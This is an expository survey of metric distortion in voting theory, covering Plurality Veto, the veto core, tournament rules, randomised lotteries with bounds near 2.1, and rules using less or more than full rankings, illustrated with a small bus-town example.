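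The order of the voters can change the winner. If the voter at 4 goes first, followed by those at 1, 2, 7 and 9, they take points from D, C, B, A and A, and A wins. A's social cost is 18, which is 1.29 times B's. The right-hand sides of the inequality for the five pairs are 9, 8, 5, 10 and 10. They add up to 42, exactly three times B's cost of 14, and A's cost is well below that bound. Worst-case proofs usually leave such a gap because they allow every voter the largest detour the triangle inequality permits, and hardly any voter in the town needs one that large.

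Plurality Veto needs only a first choice and one veto from each voter, instead of a full ranking of all $m$ candidates. But voters have to act in turn, because each veto depends on the earlier ones, and that is impractical in a large election. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) reduces the waiting. Voters first name their favourites, then small contests run in parallel, and the winners meet in later contests. With $r$ rounds, the distortion is at most $2r-1$. Two rounds are enough for a bound of 3, but then every voter has to rank all the candidates who got a first-place vote. If 100 candidates did, a three-round version would have each voter rank at most ten candidates in each of two rounds, with a bound of 5.

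### Pairing voters

The proof requires only a *perfect matching*, which pairs every voter $v$ with a voter $u$, using each voter once on each side, so that $v$ likes the winner at least as much as $u$'s first choice. Any candidate with such a matching is within a factor of 3 of the best, even if vetoes did not select it.

Munagala and Wang showed that a weaker version of the sufficient condition, in which the pairing may differ for each rival, implies distortion 3, but they could not prove that some candidate always satisfies it. A computer search found no counterexample in elections with at most 14 voters and candidates combined. Kempe independently arrived at the same condition. The next year, *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* proved that every ranking profile has a candidate with a single pairing that works against all rivals. Its rule, Plurality Matching, tests the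 candidates one after another and elects one that passes.

That proof of existence is indirect. It supposes that some elections have no such candidate, takes one with the fewest voters, and derives a contradiction from a still smaller election. Plurality Veto makes existence almost obvious, because some candidate must be the last to run out of points, and the vetoes supply the pairing. The result also applies to the older linear program of Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala, which finds the safest candidate for any given ballots. Until 2020 nobody knew how safe that candidate would be. Since a candidate with a ratio of at most 3 always exists, the program's choice never has a ratio above 3, and on many profiles its ratio is lower.

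When voters have clear favourites, the pairing argument lowers the bound from 3 to $2+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ limits their indifference as before, because the step from $u$ to her favourite adds at most $\alpha\,d(u,o)$. At $\alpha = 0$ a deterministic rule can always find the better of two candidates, but with many candidates it may miss the best one. In one example, five voters each stand at a candidate of their own, all at distance 1 from one another, while five other voters and their five favourites share one point at distance 1 from all the scattered ones. The rankings can follow the same pattern in both halves, so a rule may elect a scattered candidate, whose total distance is 9, when a candidate at the shared point has a total of 5. With more voters arranged in this way the ratio approaches 2, so the bound for deterministic rules does not come only from indifferent voters.

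### The veto core

Several candidates may have a perfect matching, and the rules so far pick one of them more or less arbitrarily. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, describe the whole set using Hall's theorem, a classical result on when a perfect matching exists. A group of voters *blocks* a candidate $c$ if the group has more members than there are first-place votes, in total, for $c$ and the candidates that at least one member ranks below $c$. A candidate has a perfect matching exactly when no group blocks it. The candidates that no group blocks make up the *veto core*, and each is within a factor of 3 of the best.

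In the town with four candidates, the voters at 1, 2 and 4 block C. They rank only D below C, and C and D together have two first places, fewer than the three voters in the group. The same group blocks D. No group blocks A or B, so the core is A and B, the two candidates that won under different veto orders.

Hervé Moulin defined a veto core in 1981, before distortion was introduced, to protect minorities. His version weights all candidates equally instead of by their first-place votes, so a group with a given share of the voters can block about the same share of the candidates. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) shows that Plurality Veto, Moulin's vote-by-veto rule, and serial dictatorship, in which people pick goods in turn, are instances of one procedure.

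Kizilkaya and Kempe wanted a rule fit for real elections, and Plurality Veto is not one, because its result can depend on who votes first. It also shuts out every candidate without a first place, even one who is second on every ballot. Their *simultaneous veto* repairs both faults. All candidates start in the race, with support equal to their first places. From time 0 to time 1, every voter wears down the support of her least-liked remaining candidate at a rate of one point per unit of time. A candidate is out when its support is gone and a voter still opposes it. In the town, the race runs like this:

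| Time | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 4/3 | 1 | 1 | out |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | out | out |
| 8/9 | out | 5/9 | out | out |
| 1 | out | 0 | out | out |

At first the voters at 1, 2 and 4 lower D's score while those at 7 and 9 lower A's. When D is eliminated, the first three start lowering C's score. Once C is eliminated, the voters at 1 and 2 lower B's score while the other three lower A's until A is eliminated. B wins, and the result doesn't depend on any order of voting. In the two-voter example, where each candidate has one supporter, both candidates last until time 1 and the result is a tie, which seems right.

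All the winners are in the veto core, so the rule has distortion 3. It also treats all voters and all candidates alike. A candidate with a majority of first places wins, and a winner who moves up on someone's ballot still wins. However, the rule can elect a candidate even when every voter prefers the same other candidate. If two voters rank the candidates P, Q, R, S and S, Q, R, P, all four tie, although both voters prefer Q to R. One can remove candidates like R afterwards.

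Simultaneous veto may also pass over a Condorcet winner. Suppose there are seven voters and candidates Z, P, Q, R and S. Two voters put Z last, four put Z second, each behind a different rival, and one puts Z first. Z beats each rival by four votes to three, but because it has only one first place, the two voters who put it last are enough to block it. A Condorcet winner is always within a factor of 3 of the best candidate, so a rule can elect one whenever it exists and use simultaneous veto otherwise. Kizilkaya and Kempe note that this does not raise the distortion. The example also shows that the veto core can leave out candidates with the same guarantee.

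The starting points control how much weight the rule gives to small groups. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) analyses a family of rules in which candidates earn starting points for every ballot that ranks them among the top $k$. Raising $k$ protects minorities more but increases the distortion, which is $2\min(k+1,m)-1$, or 3 for $k = 1$ and 5 for $k = 2$. For every $k$, however, the winner's distance from its farthest voter is at most 3 times the smallest such distance for any candidate.

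When the core has several members, a rule can use other information to choose among them. For example, a town with rough estimates of the distances could use them to choose between A and B and still keep the bound of 3.

### Rules that use only head-to-head results

Plurality Veto uses each voter's first choice and their least favorite among the remaining candidates. Head-to-head counts don't provide this information, because they record how many voters prefer P to Q for every pair, but not how each voter ranks the candidates. These counts are easy to collect, because different voters can be asked about different pairs, and developers already gather them to train language models on people's choices between two outputs. Charikar and colleagues give this as one reason to study *tournament rules*, which use only head-to-head counts.

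If a rule uses only the winner of each contest, Copeland's 5 is the best possible. Rules that also use the margins can do better. Munagala and Wang's proof that 4.236 is the limit covers only rules of their own type, with other thresholds in place of 61.8%, although *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* describes it as the limit for all deterministic rules that use margins. In 2025, Charikar and colleagues found a margin-based rule with distortion 3.9312. They also proved that no deterministic tournament rule gets below 3.1128, so exact pairwise counts are not enough to reach 3.

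Their lower bound uses five candidates in a cycle. 64% of voters prefer candidate 0 to 1, 68% prefer 1 to 2, 72% prefer 2 to 3, 76% prefer 3 to 4, and 61% prefer 4 to 0. Starting from the 61%, each share is about 5.6% larger than the one before it. For each candidate, the paper gives a full set of ballots that produces exactly these counts, and distances under which that candidate's total distance from the voters is at least 3.1128 times that of the candidate that beats it in the cycle. Because the counts are identical, a tournament rule elects the same candidate for all five sets of ballots, and for one of those sets the winner is the candidate with the 3.1128 ratio. The shares have to be uneven. Munagala and Wang had shown that when the shares look the same from every candidate's position in a cycle, as they do in the three-voter cycle in the triangle, every candidate's total distance is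 at most 3 times that of the best candidate.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, raised the lower bound to 3.1828 with a construction of 17 candidates, and lowered the upper bound to $1+2\sqrt2$, about 3.8284. The uncovered set links a winner to a rival through one other candidate, and the 2025 rule through at most a few. Lin and Wang allow chains of any length. Longer chains do not weaken their bound, even though using two majorities in a row instead of one had raised the earlier bound from 3 to 5. For any split of the candidates into two groups, with the winner in one and the end of the chain in the other, their comparison needs only one link that crosses between the groups, and the chain always contains one.

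| Number of candidates | Best known guarantee of a deterministic tournament rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 3, the best possible |
| 5 or 6 | 3.3346 |
| Any number | 3.8284 |

The figure of 3.8284 is exact for Lin and Wang's rule, and its worst case has only two candidates. The rule can elect the one that just over 41.4% of voters prefer, if the fixed order for breaking ties favours that candidate. Majority rule would do better there, which suggests that the true limit is lower than 3.8284, though nobody has proved it.

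Using slightly more information than pairwise comparisons closes most of the gap to 3. Charikar and colleagues also consider rules that use only the number of voters who like each member of a group of $k$ candidates best and the number who like each member least. The distortion approaches 3 as $k$ grows. Their rule resembles simultaneous veto, but it computes starting support and rates of loss from these group counts instead of from the ballots.

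## Randomised rules and the bound near 2.1

In the two-voter example, a coin toss lowers the worst ratio from 3 to 2, because the placement that is worst for W is the one where X is best. Good lotteries for larger elections likewise spread the probability over candidates that do badly under different metrics. The best known lottery rule has distortion 2.1248, and no lottery rule can get below 2.11264.

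| Rule | How it draws the winner | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Random Dictatorship | First choice of a random voter | 3 |
| Maximal lottery | Equilibrium of a game between two players who name candidates | 3 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with RaDiUS | Sometimes a random voter's favourite from a shortlist instead | 2.753 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with a veto lottery | Half the time by points held during a veto race | 2.5 |
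| Stable 2-lottery | Equilibrium of a game with two draws against one challenger | 2.333 |
| Random-size stable lottery | The same game with a random number of draws | 2.1441 |
| Generalised stable lottery | The same game with a tailored payoff | 2.1248 |

### Random Dictatorship

The simplest lottery draws a voter at random and elects her first choice. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, and independently Anshelevich and Postl, proved that its distortion is at most 3. Let $o$ be the best candidate, $u$ the voter drawn, and $t$ her first choice. The inequality behind Plurality Veto holds here for any voter $v$:

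$$d(v,t) \le d(v,o) + 2\,d(u,o).$$

Plurality Veto uses the vetoes to choose a partner $u$ for each $v$, but here $u$ is drawn at random. Averaged over $u$, the last term is twice the average distance to $o$, so summing over $v$ shows that the expected social cost is at most three times that of $o$. For the drawn voter we can use $d(u,t) \le d(u,o)$ directly, which lowers the bound to $3 - 2/n$ for $n$ voters. With two voters the bound is 2, and the rule is the coin toss.

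The bound approaches 3 as the electorate grows because a good candidate may be nobody's first choice. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives an example shaped like a star. Each of $n$ voters stands halfway along her own arm of length 1, with her favourite candidate at the end. One more candidate, at the centre, is second on every ballot. With ten voters, the total distance to the centre is 5, and to any of the favourites it is 14. Any lottery over the favourites therefore has a ratio of 2.8.

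A rule with distortion below 3 in large elections must sometimes elect a candidate who is nobody's first choice. It must also use more than head-to-head counts, because Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala showed that rules limited to those counts cannot get below 3, even with randomisation.

### Why 2 is out of reach

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured that some lottery rule has distortion 2. An election with 20 voters and three candidates refutes this. The table gives two placements that fit the same ballots, with distances listed in the order A, Z, B.

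| Voters | Ranking | Distances if Z is best | Distances if A is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A, Z, B | 1, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 2 |
| 9 | B, Z, A | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | Z, A, B | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 1 | Z, B, A | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Social cost** | | **40, 18, 40** | **11, 29, 31** |

In a third placement, the mirror image of the last column, B is best and the costs are 31, 29 and 11. If a lottery elects Z with probability $q$, its expected ratio is $(40 - 22q)/18$ in the placement where Z is best. Its ratios in the other two placements average $(21 + 8q)/11$, so at least one of them is at least that large. As $q$ grows, the first expression falls and the second rises, and they meet at $q \approx 0.16$, where both are about 2.026. Every lottery therefore has a ratio of at least 2.02 in at least one of the placements.

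Elections with more candidates raise the bound. Pulyassary and Swamy proved a lower bound of 2.0631 with seven candidates. Charikar and Ramakrishnan independently found a family of elections that gives a bound approaching 2.1126 as the number of candidates grows. Nobody has improved on that bound since 2022.

### One number per candidate

Along with their lower bound, Charikar and Ramakrishnan introduced *biased metrics*, which nearly all later work uses. A lottery's distortion is its worst case over all consistent metrics, and a metric has one distance for each voter-candidate pair. A biased metric is specified by only one number per candidate, its distance $\rho(c) = d(c,o)$ from the best candidate $o$.

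Once we fix these numbers, the ballots limit how close a voter can be to $o$ and how much farther she can be from the others. If she ranks $c$ above $c'$, then

$$\rho(c) \le d(v,o) + d(v,c) \le d(v,o) + d(v,c') \le 2\,d(v,o) + \rho(c').$$

So a voter $v$ who ranks $c$ above $c'$ is at least $\frac12(\rho(c) - \rho(c'))$ from $o$, where $\rho(c)$ is the distance from $c$ to $o$. She can be at $o$ only if she never ranks a candidate above one that is closer to $o$. If she ranks $c$ no higher than $b$, then $d(v,b) \le d(v,c) \le d(v,o) + \rho(c)$. Her distance to $b$ therefore exceeds her distance to $o$ by at most the smallest $\rho(c)$ among the candidates she ranks no higher than $b$.

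In the biased metric, both limits hold with equality for every voter. It therefore minimises the cost of $o$ and maximises how much the others exceed it, so no other metric with the same $\rho$ is worse for any lottery. Both placements in the table above are biased metrics. In the last column, $\rho$ is 0 for A and 2 for Z and B. The voter with the ranking Z, A, B puts Z above A, so she is at distance 1 from A and no farther than that from Z. She ranks nothing below B, so her distance from B is $1 + 2 = 3$.

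Let $R_v$ be twice voter $v$'s distance to $o$ in the biased metric, and let $L_v$ be her expected distance to the drawn candidate minus her distance to $o$. A lottery has distortion at most $1 + 2\lambda$ exactly when the average of $L_v$ over the voters is at most $\lambda$ times the average of $R_v$, for every $o$ and $\rho$.

### Maximal lotteries

The *maximal lottery*, which Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s, is the equilibrium strategy in a game between two players. Each player names a candidate, possibly at random, and a random voter picks the one she prefers. No candidate beats this lottery with probability above one half. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players always name it. In the three-voter cycle, they name each candidate with probability one third.

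Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, proved that this rule has distortion 3. It uses only head-to-head counts, and no rule limited to those counts can do better. Deterministic rules with the same information cannot get below 3.1828.

The 20-voter election shows the weakness of the maximal lottery. Z beats A and B by 11 votes to 9 each, so the lottery elects Z with certainty. In the placement where A is best, nine of the 20 voters stand exactly at A, and the ratio is 29/11, or about 2.64. Charikar and colleagues proved that whenever a maximal lottery has a ratio close to 3, nearly half the voters are tightly clustered around the best candidate.

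If well over half of all voters prefer one candidate to another, some voter in that cluster does too, so the first candidate cannot be much farther than the second from the best one. The rule RaDiUS uses this fact. It draws a random voter and elects her favourite from the weighted uncovered set, a shortlist that Munagala and Wang built from heavy head-to-head defeats. A mixture of RaDiUS and the maximal lottery has distortion at most 2.753, the first proven constant bound below 3.

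### Adding a veto lottery

In August 2026 Fabian Frank and Qilin Ye independently lowered the bound to 2.5 with a simpler mixture. Their rule uses a maximal lottery half the time and a lottery based on Kizilkaya and Kempe's simultaneous veto the other half. This *veto lottery* gives each candidate a probability proportional to the points it holds, added up over the whole race.

In the bus town with four candidates, the lotteries look like this:

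| Lottery | A | B | C | D | Expected total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Dictatorship | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 18.7 |
| Veto lottery | 38.5% | 34.8% | 20% | 6.7% | 17.2 |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| Half and half | 19.3% | 67.4% | 10% | 3.3% | 15.6 |

The last row mixes the second and third rows. The maximal lottery is optimal here because the Condorcet winner B is also the best candidate, but it has no protection when the two differ.

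*Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (Jia and Peng, 2026) gives a short proof of the bound. Take any set $I$ of candidates, and call the rest outsiders. For each member of $I$, find the share of voters who rank some outsider above it, and let $q$ be the smallest of these shares. Let $\ell$ be the probability that the candidate drawn by the lottery is an outsider whom a random voter ranks below every member of $I$. If $\ell \le \lambda q$ for every $I$, the lottery has distortion at most $1 + 2\lambda$.

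For the veto lottery, $\ell \le q^2$. Let $P(t)$ be the outsiders' share of the original points at time $t$. As long as an outsider $j$ has points, every voter who ranks all of $I$ above $j$ is taking points from some outsider. So $P$ falls at least as fast as the share of such voters, and

$$\ell \le 2\int_0^1 \bigl(-P'(t)\bigr)P(t)\,dt = P(0)^2.$$

$P(0)$ is the share of voters whose first choice is an outsider. None of them ranks a member of $I$ above all outsiders, so $P(0) \le q$.

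For the maximal lottery, $\ell$ is at most both $q$ and $\frac12$. The half-and-half mixture therefore has $\ell \le \frac12 q^2 + \frac12\min(q, \frac12)$, which is never more than $\frac34 q$. With $\lambda = \frac34$, the distortion is at most 2.5. The veto lottery brings the bound below $q$ when $q$ is small, and the cap of $\frac12$ does so when $q$ is large. Frank also found elections where this mixture's distortion reaches 2.5, so a better bound needed a different rule.

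### Several draws against one challenger

Stable lotteries come from a variant of the game behind the maximal lottery. One player, the defender, makes $k$ independent draws from her lottery, and the other names a single challenger, which wins only if a random voter prefers it to all $k$ draws. An equilibrium strategy for the defender is a *stable $k$-lottery*, which gives every challenger a winning probability of at most $1/(k+1)$. If the defender could see the other player's lottery, she could copy it, and each of the $k+1$ draws would be equally likely to be the voter's favourite. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, she can do as well without seeing it.

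For $k=1$ this is the maximal lottery, and as $k$ grows it approaches Random Dictatorship, because only a candidate near the top of a ballot can beat many draws. Both extremes have distortion 3, but the distortion is lower for $k$ in between. Cai and colleagues proved that it is exactly 7/3 for $k=2$ and $k=3$, and about 2.38 for $k=4$.

In the 20-voter election, the stable 2-lottery is a coin toss between A and B. The two voters who rank Z first always prefer it to both draws. Each of the other 18 prefers Z to both draws only if both are her last choice, which happens with probability one quarter. A random voter therefore prefers Z to both draws with probability 6.5/20, just under one third. If Z is the best candidate, the coin toss has a ratio of 40/18, or about 2.22.

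A stable 2-lottery depends only on how voters rank groups of three candidates, not on their full ballots. Cai and colleagues proved that no rule using only that information can guarantee distortion below 7/3. For groups of four, the lower bound is 11/5, and a rule related to the stable lottery achieves it.

### The potential argument

If $L_v \le \lambda R_v$ held for every voter, averaging over voters would prove the bound. The inequality can fail for voters at the best candidate, who have $R_v = 0 $ but can have a large $L_v$. The proof handles these voters by transferring amounts between voters that cancel in the average.

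The transfer relies on the fact that if we draw $k+1$ candidates from a stable $k$-lottery and a random voter chooses her favourite, her choice has the same distribution as a single draw. We write $\Phi$ for the *potential*, which can be any function of a candidate's distance from the best candidate. For each voter, we take the expected potential of her favourite among $k+1$ draws and subtract the expected potential of a single draw. These differences average to zero over all voters.

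With an increasing $\Phi$, a voter at the best candidate receives a negative amount, because her favourite among several draws tends to be closer to the best candidate than a single draw is. This offsets her large $L_v$. A voter with the opposite taste receives a positive amount, but she is far from the best candidate, so her $R_v$ leaves room for it. For a suitable $\Phi$, the sum of $L_v$ and the transfer is at most

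$$R_v \int_0^1 \max\bigl((k+1)s^{k-1} - 1,\ 0\bigr)\,ds$$

for every voter. For $k=2$ the integrand is $3s-1$ from $s=\frac13$ upwards, and the integral is $\frac23$. That gives $1 + 2\cdot\frac23 = \frac73$.

### From 7/3 to 2.1248

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) also randomises the number of draws. The defender must fix her lottery before she knows this number, and averaging separate stable lotteries for each number would not give the same guarantee. A rule that randomly makes 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws has distortion at most 2.1441. Shah also proved that no rule with a fixed distribution of the number of draws gets below 2.136, so changing the distribution could lower the bound by no more than 0.01.

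Let $r$ be the probability that a voter prefers the challenger to one draw from the lottery. With $k$ draws, the challenger wins her vote with probability $r^k$. The generalised stable lotteries of Cai and colleagues replace $r^k$ with a non-decreasing function $g(r)$, which the designer chooses to make the distortion small.

Voters who prefer the best candidate to everything in the lottery raise the distortion most, because they can be located at the best candidate and add nothing to its cost. So $g$ should be much higher at $r=1$ than on average, which limits how many such voters there can be. A second family of hard elections keeps $g$ low at small $r$. With a $g$ fitted to these constraints, the first version of the paper, from September 2026, reached a bound of 2.13713, and the November revision reached 2.1248. The exact optimum for this family is about 2.12466, which a proof checked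 in Lean confirms to within 0.00001.

The best known rule now has a distortion only about 0.012 above the lower bound of 2.11264. Any further improvement must come from a rule outside this family. Cai and colleagues call the election used to prove the lower bound unnatural, and doubt that a natural rule would match the bound exactly.

AI models found much of this. Cai and colleagues proposed studying stable lotteries. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then proved the 7/3 bound, including the voter-by-voter analysis and the potential, and later lowered the general version to about 2.137. GPT-6 Astra found the exact optimum and wrote the Lean proof. Cai and colleagues spent several weeks with the models simplifying the arguments for human readers. Shah also obtained all the proofs by closely guiding GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked them by hand.

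### How little randomness is enough

These lotteries can give some probability to many candidates, including ones that most voters find unacceptable. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked whether it is enough to publish a short list of fixed length, possibly with repeated names, and draw one entry with equal chances. They proved that some constant length keeps the distortion below 3 for any number of voters and candidates, and conjectured that two names are enough.

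Jia and Peng showed that 164 names are enough. They sample the list from a good lottery, which works only if every candidate in the lottery is tolerable. A terrible candidate with a tiny probability does little harm in the lottery, but once sampled into a list of $K$ names it has a probability of at least $1/K$. The veto lottery can include such candidates, so Jia and Peng first remove candidates that drop out of the veto race early. As the list grows, the distortion slowly approaches 2.5. Their bound for 10,000 names is about 2.61.

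In November 2026, Seddighin and Seddighin proved that randomising between two candidates is enough to get distortion below 3 if their probabilities may differ. The gain is so small that one would have to take the logarithm of its reciprocal at least 4,005 times to get down to 1. The two did not try to increase this gain. The conjecture, which requires equal probabilities, is still open.

A lottery over two candidates cannot guarantee a distortion below 7/3. *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (2026) supplies the main step. Suppose a share $\beta$ of the voters prefer some candidate $c$ to everyone in the lottery. In the biased metric that places every other candidate at distance 2 from $c$, no voter is more than 1 from $c$, and the voters in that share are 2 farther from every possible winner than from $c$. The expected average distance from the voters to the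 winner is therefore at least $1 + 2\beta$ times their average distance to $c$. In some elections, for any two candidates, about two thirds of the voters prefer some third candidate to both, which gives $1 + \frac43 = \frac73$.

The gain is much larger when some candidate is popular. If a share $r$ of the voters rank candidate $b$ first, Seddighin and Seddighin give a lottery over two candidates with distortion at most

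$$3 - \frac{2r^2}{1 - r + r^2}.$$

Split the average distance to the best candidate $o$ into a part $x$ from $b$'s supporters and a part $y$ from everyone else.

- Each supporter is at least as close to $b$ as to $o$, so $d(b,o)$ is at most twice her distance to $o$. Averaged over the supporters, that gives $d(b,o) \le 2x/r$. Only the other voters can lose by electing $b$, so the average cost of $b$ exceeds that of $o$ by at most $2(1-r)x/r$.
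- The second candidate, $a$, wins a simultaneous veto in which all voters veto but only the first choices of the other voters earn starting points. The argument for Plurality Veto then shows that the average cost of $a$ exceeds that of $o$ by at most $2y/(1-r)$.

The lottery elects $b$ with probability $r/(1-r+r^2)$ and $a$ otherwise. The expected excess is at most $2(1-r)/(1-r+r^2)$ times $x+y$, which gives the formula. If a quarter of the voters rank $b$ first, the bound is 2.85. If half do, the bound is 7/3 and $b$ wins with probability two thirds.

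### One draw for one decision

All these figures are averages over the draw, but a single election has only one outcome, and in the two-voter example that outcome has a ratio of 3 half the time. The ratio can be higher in larger elections. Cai, Gao and colleagues proved that any candidate a maximal lottery can draw has a ratio below 8.124, but the veto lottery has no such limit. Even the lottery above, with $r = \frac12$ and an average bound of 7/3, guarantees only that the ratio is at most 5 when it draws $a$. With a deterministic rule such as Plurality Veto, the ratio never exceeds 3.

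The lottery also may not gain anything on average in a given election. If both placements in the two-voter example are equally likely, simply electing W has an expected ratio of 2, the same as the coin toss. The toss helps only if the true placement is the bad one for the rule's choice. This matters to someone who wants a guarantee without assuming how likely each placement is, but much less to someone who has even rough evidence about the distances and could use it.

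A lottery makes most sense when the candidates are nearly tied. Many real elections break ties by lot, and a coin toss treats the two voters in that example alike, which no deterministic choice can do. Charikar and colleagues add that some decisions allow shares instead of chances. A city can split a budget between projects in proportion to their probabilities, and Rome's two consuls took turns in charge each month. If costs grow in proportion to the shares, the town gets the lottery's average cost for certain. For a single mayor and a wide field, a deterministic rule with a guaranteed bound of 3 seems better, unless the town can first rule out the worst candidates.

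## Ballots that reveal less or more than a ranking

Plurality Veto reaches the bound of 3 only if every voter can consider all the candidates. Voters won't do that in a consultation with several hundred statements, so a rule there has to work with less than a ranking. In other settings, voters can report more than a ranking, such as how strongly they prefer one candidate to another, which sometimes lets a deterministic rule achieve a bound below 3. The table lists the information a deterministic rule may use in an election with $m$ candidates, roughly from least to most informative.

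| What the rule knows | Best known distortion |
|---|---|
| First choices | $2m-1$ |
| Top two choices | $m-1$, from six candidates up |
| Answers to $t$ pairwise comparisons per voter | order $m/t$ |
| Approvals cast after a poll of first choices | 4.236 |
| Full rankings | 3 |
| Rankings and the distances between candidates | 3 |
| Rankings and whether each preference is strong or weak | 1.83 with two candidates, otherwise 3 |
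| Distances between candidates, and approvals relative to each voter's favourite | 2.414 |
| Rankings and exact strengths of preference | 1.414 with two candidates, otherwise 2 |
| All distances | 1 |

### The top of the ballot

Plurality's $2m-1$ is the best distortion that a deterministic rule can achieve with first choices alone. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved more generally that if each voter reports only the candidates in $k$ fixed places of her ranking, a deterministic rule has distortion at least $(2m-k)/k$. With ten candidates, that is 19 for one place and 9 for two. Encoding the rankings differently doesn't help much, because a deterministic rule that gets $b$ bits about each ranking in a single round still has distortion at least $(2m-4)/b - 1$. Lotteries need far less information, and Kempe gives one that uses only first choices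 and has distortion $3 - 2/m$, the best possible with such ballots.

For ballots with two choices, Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, found the exact limits. They are 3 for three candidates, where two choices amount to a full ranking, about 3.83 for four, about 4.12 for five, and $m-1$ from six candidates up. The paper also gives the exact worst ratio for electing any candidate $w$:

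$$1 + 2\max\left(\frac{1-t_w}{t_w},\ \max_{c \ne w}\frac{1-p_{wc}}{1-f_c}\right).$$

Here $t_w$ is the share of ballots that name $w$, $p_{wc}$ is the share that place $w$ above $c$ (including those that name only $w$), and $f_c$ is the share with $c$ first. If the first fraction is larger, the ratio is $2/t_w - 1$. Some candidate is named on at least $2/m$ of the ballots, and substituting $t_w = 2/m$ gives $m-1$.

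In the bus town with four candidates, the formula gives 2.5 for A and 3 for B, so a rule that minimises the worst ratio elects A, although B has the smaller total distance. This is partly because the ballot of the voter at 9 doesn't count for B against A. She prefers B to A, but her two choices are D and C.

### Approval with a poll

In approval voting each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The difficulty is where she should stop. If everybody approves a fixed number of favourites, the distortion has no limit. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, use a poll of first choices to settle this. Each voter goes down her ranking and approves candidates until the ones she has approved hold at least a share $k$ of all first choices. The distortion is then

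$$\max\left(\frac{2-k}{k},\ \frac{3-k}{1-k}\right).$$

The two expressions are equal at $k \approx 38.2\%$, where both are about 4.236. No rule that treats voters alike and uses only the poll and the approvals can do better.

In the bus town, 38.2% of five voters rounds up to two, so each voter approves candidates in order of preference until they cover two first choices. The voters at 1 and 2 approve only A, the voter at 4 approves B and A, the voter at 7 approves C and B, and the voter at 9 approves D and C. A wins with three approvals. With $k = \frac12$, each voter must cover three first choices, so all five approve B, who wins. The worst case for $k = \frac12$ is 5, which is a weaker guarantee, but $k = \frac12$ gives the better winner here.

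The same proof covers a simpler rule, which finds the smallest $r$ for which some candidate is in the top $r$ places on at least half the ballots and elects that candidate. Frank and Peters show that its distortion is at most 5, improving on the earlier bound of 11.

### A few comparisons per voter

Even an approval ballot requires a voter to consider every candidate. In *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, Ebadian, Halpern and Micha study what a rule can achieve if it can ask each voter only $t$ questions, each about which of two candidates she prefers. One of their motivations is Polis, a platform where participants write comments on an issue and vote on one another's, but each sees only a small fraction of the comments.

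The limit follows from a counting argument. With $n$ voters the rule asks at most $tn$ questions, each about two candidates, so some candidate $a$ comes up in at most $2tn/m$ of them. Let the voters who were asked about $a$ be at distance 1 from every candidate. If the rule elects $a$, suppose the other voters are at distance 2 from $a$ and 0 from every other candidate. If it elects anyone else, suppose the other voters are at distance 0 from $a$ and 2 from every other candidate. Both arrangements are consistent with the voters' answers, and in both the ratio is at least $m/t - 1$.

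With 500 statements and ten questions per participant, this bound is 49. A rule that asks voters one after another and chooses each question based on earlier answers matches the bound up to a constant factor. If the organisers must fix all the questions in advance, the order rises from $m/t$ to $m^2/t$. By comparison, Plurality Veto needs at most $2m-2$ comparisons from each voter, or 998 for 500 statements.

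### Where the candidates are

Information about the candidates may be available before anyone votes. Politicians have voting records, for example, and anyone can read the statements in a consultation. Anshelevich and Zhu (2018), in *Ordinal Approximation for Social Choice, Matching, and Facility Location Problems*, assume that the rule can use the exact distance between every two candidates, while the voters still report only preferences.

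Knowing the distance between the candidates does not lower the deterministic bound. W and X are 2 apart in both placements of the two-voter example, so this distance does not determine whether voter 1 is midway between them and voter 2 is at X, or voter 1 is at W and voter 2 is midway. Whichever candidate the rule elects, the ratio can therefore be 3.

Known distances between candidates do shorten the ballot, because a first choice is then enough to reach 3. The rule moves each voter to her favourite candidate and elects the candidate with the smallest total distance from these new positions. Let $t_v$ be voter $v$'s favourite, $w$ the winner and $o$ the best candidate. For each voter,

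$$d(v,w) \le d(v,t_v) + d(t_v,w).$$

The first term is at most $d(v,o)$. Summed over all voters, the second term is at most the sum of $d(t_v,o)$, because $w$ minimises the total distance to the $t_v$. As in the proof for Plurality Veto, $d(t_v,o) \le 2\,d(v,o)$. So the winner's social cost is at most three times the best.

With the original three candidates in the bus town, placing each voter at their first choice puts two voters at A, one at B and two at C. The total distances are then 18 to A, 14 to B and 17 to C, so B wins despite having the fewest first choices. With ten candidates, knowing their positions reduces the worst case for first-choice ballots from 19 to 3.

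When a rule judges candidates by their median distance from the voters, the voters' rankings alone allow a worst-case ratio of 5. Anshelevich and Zhu lower this to 3 by having each candidate also rank the other candidates by distance. In a consultation where the people who wrote the statements also vote, their ballots could supply these extra rankings.

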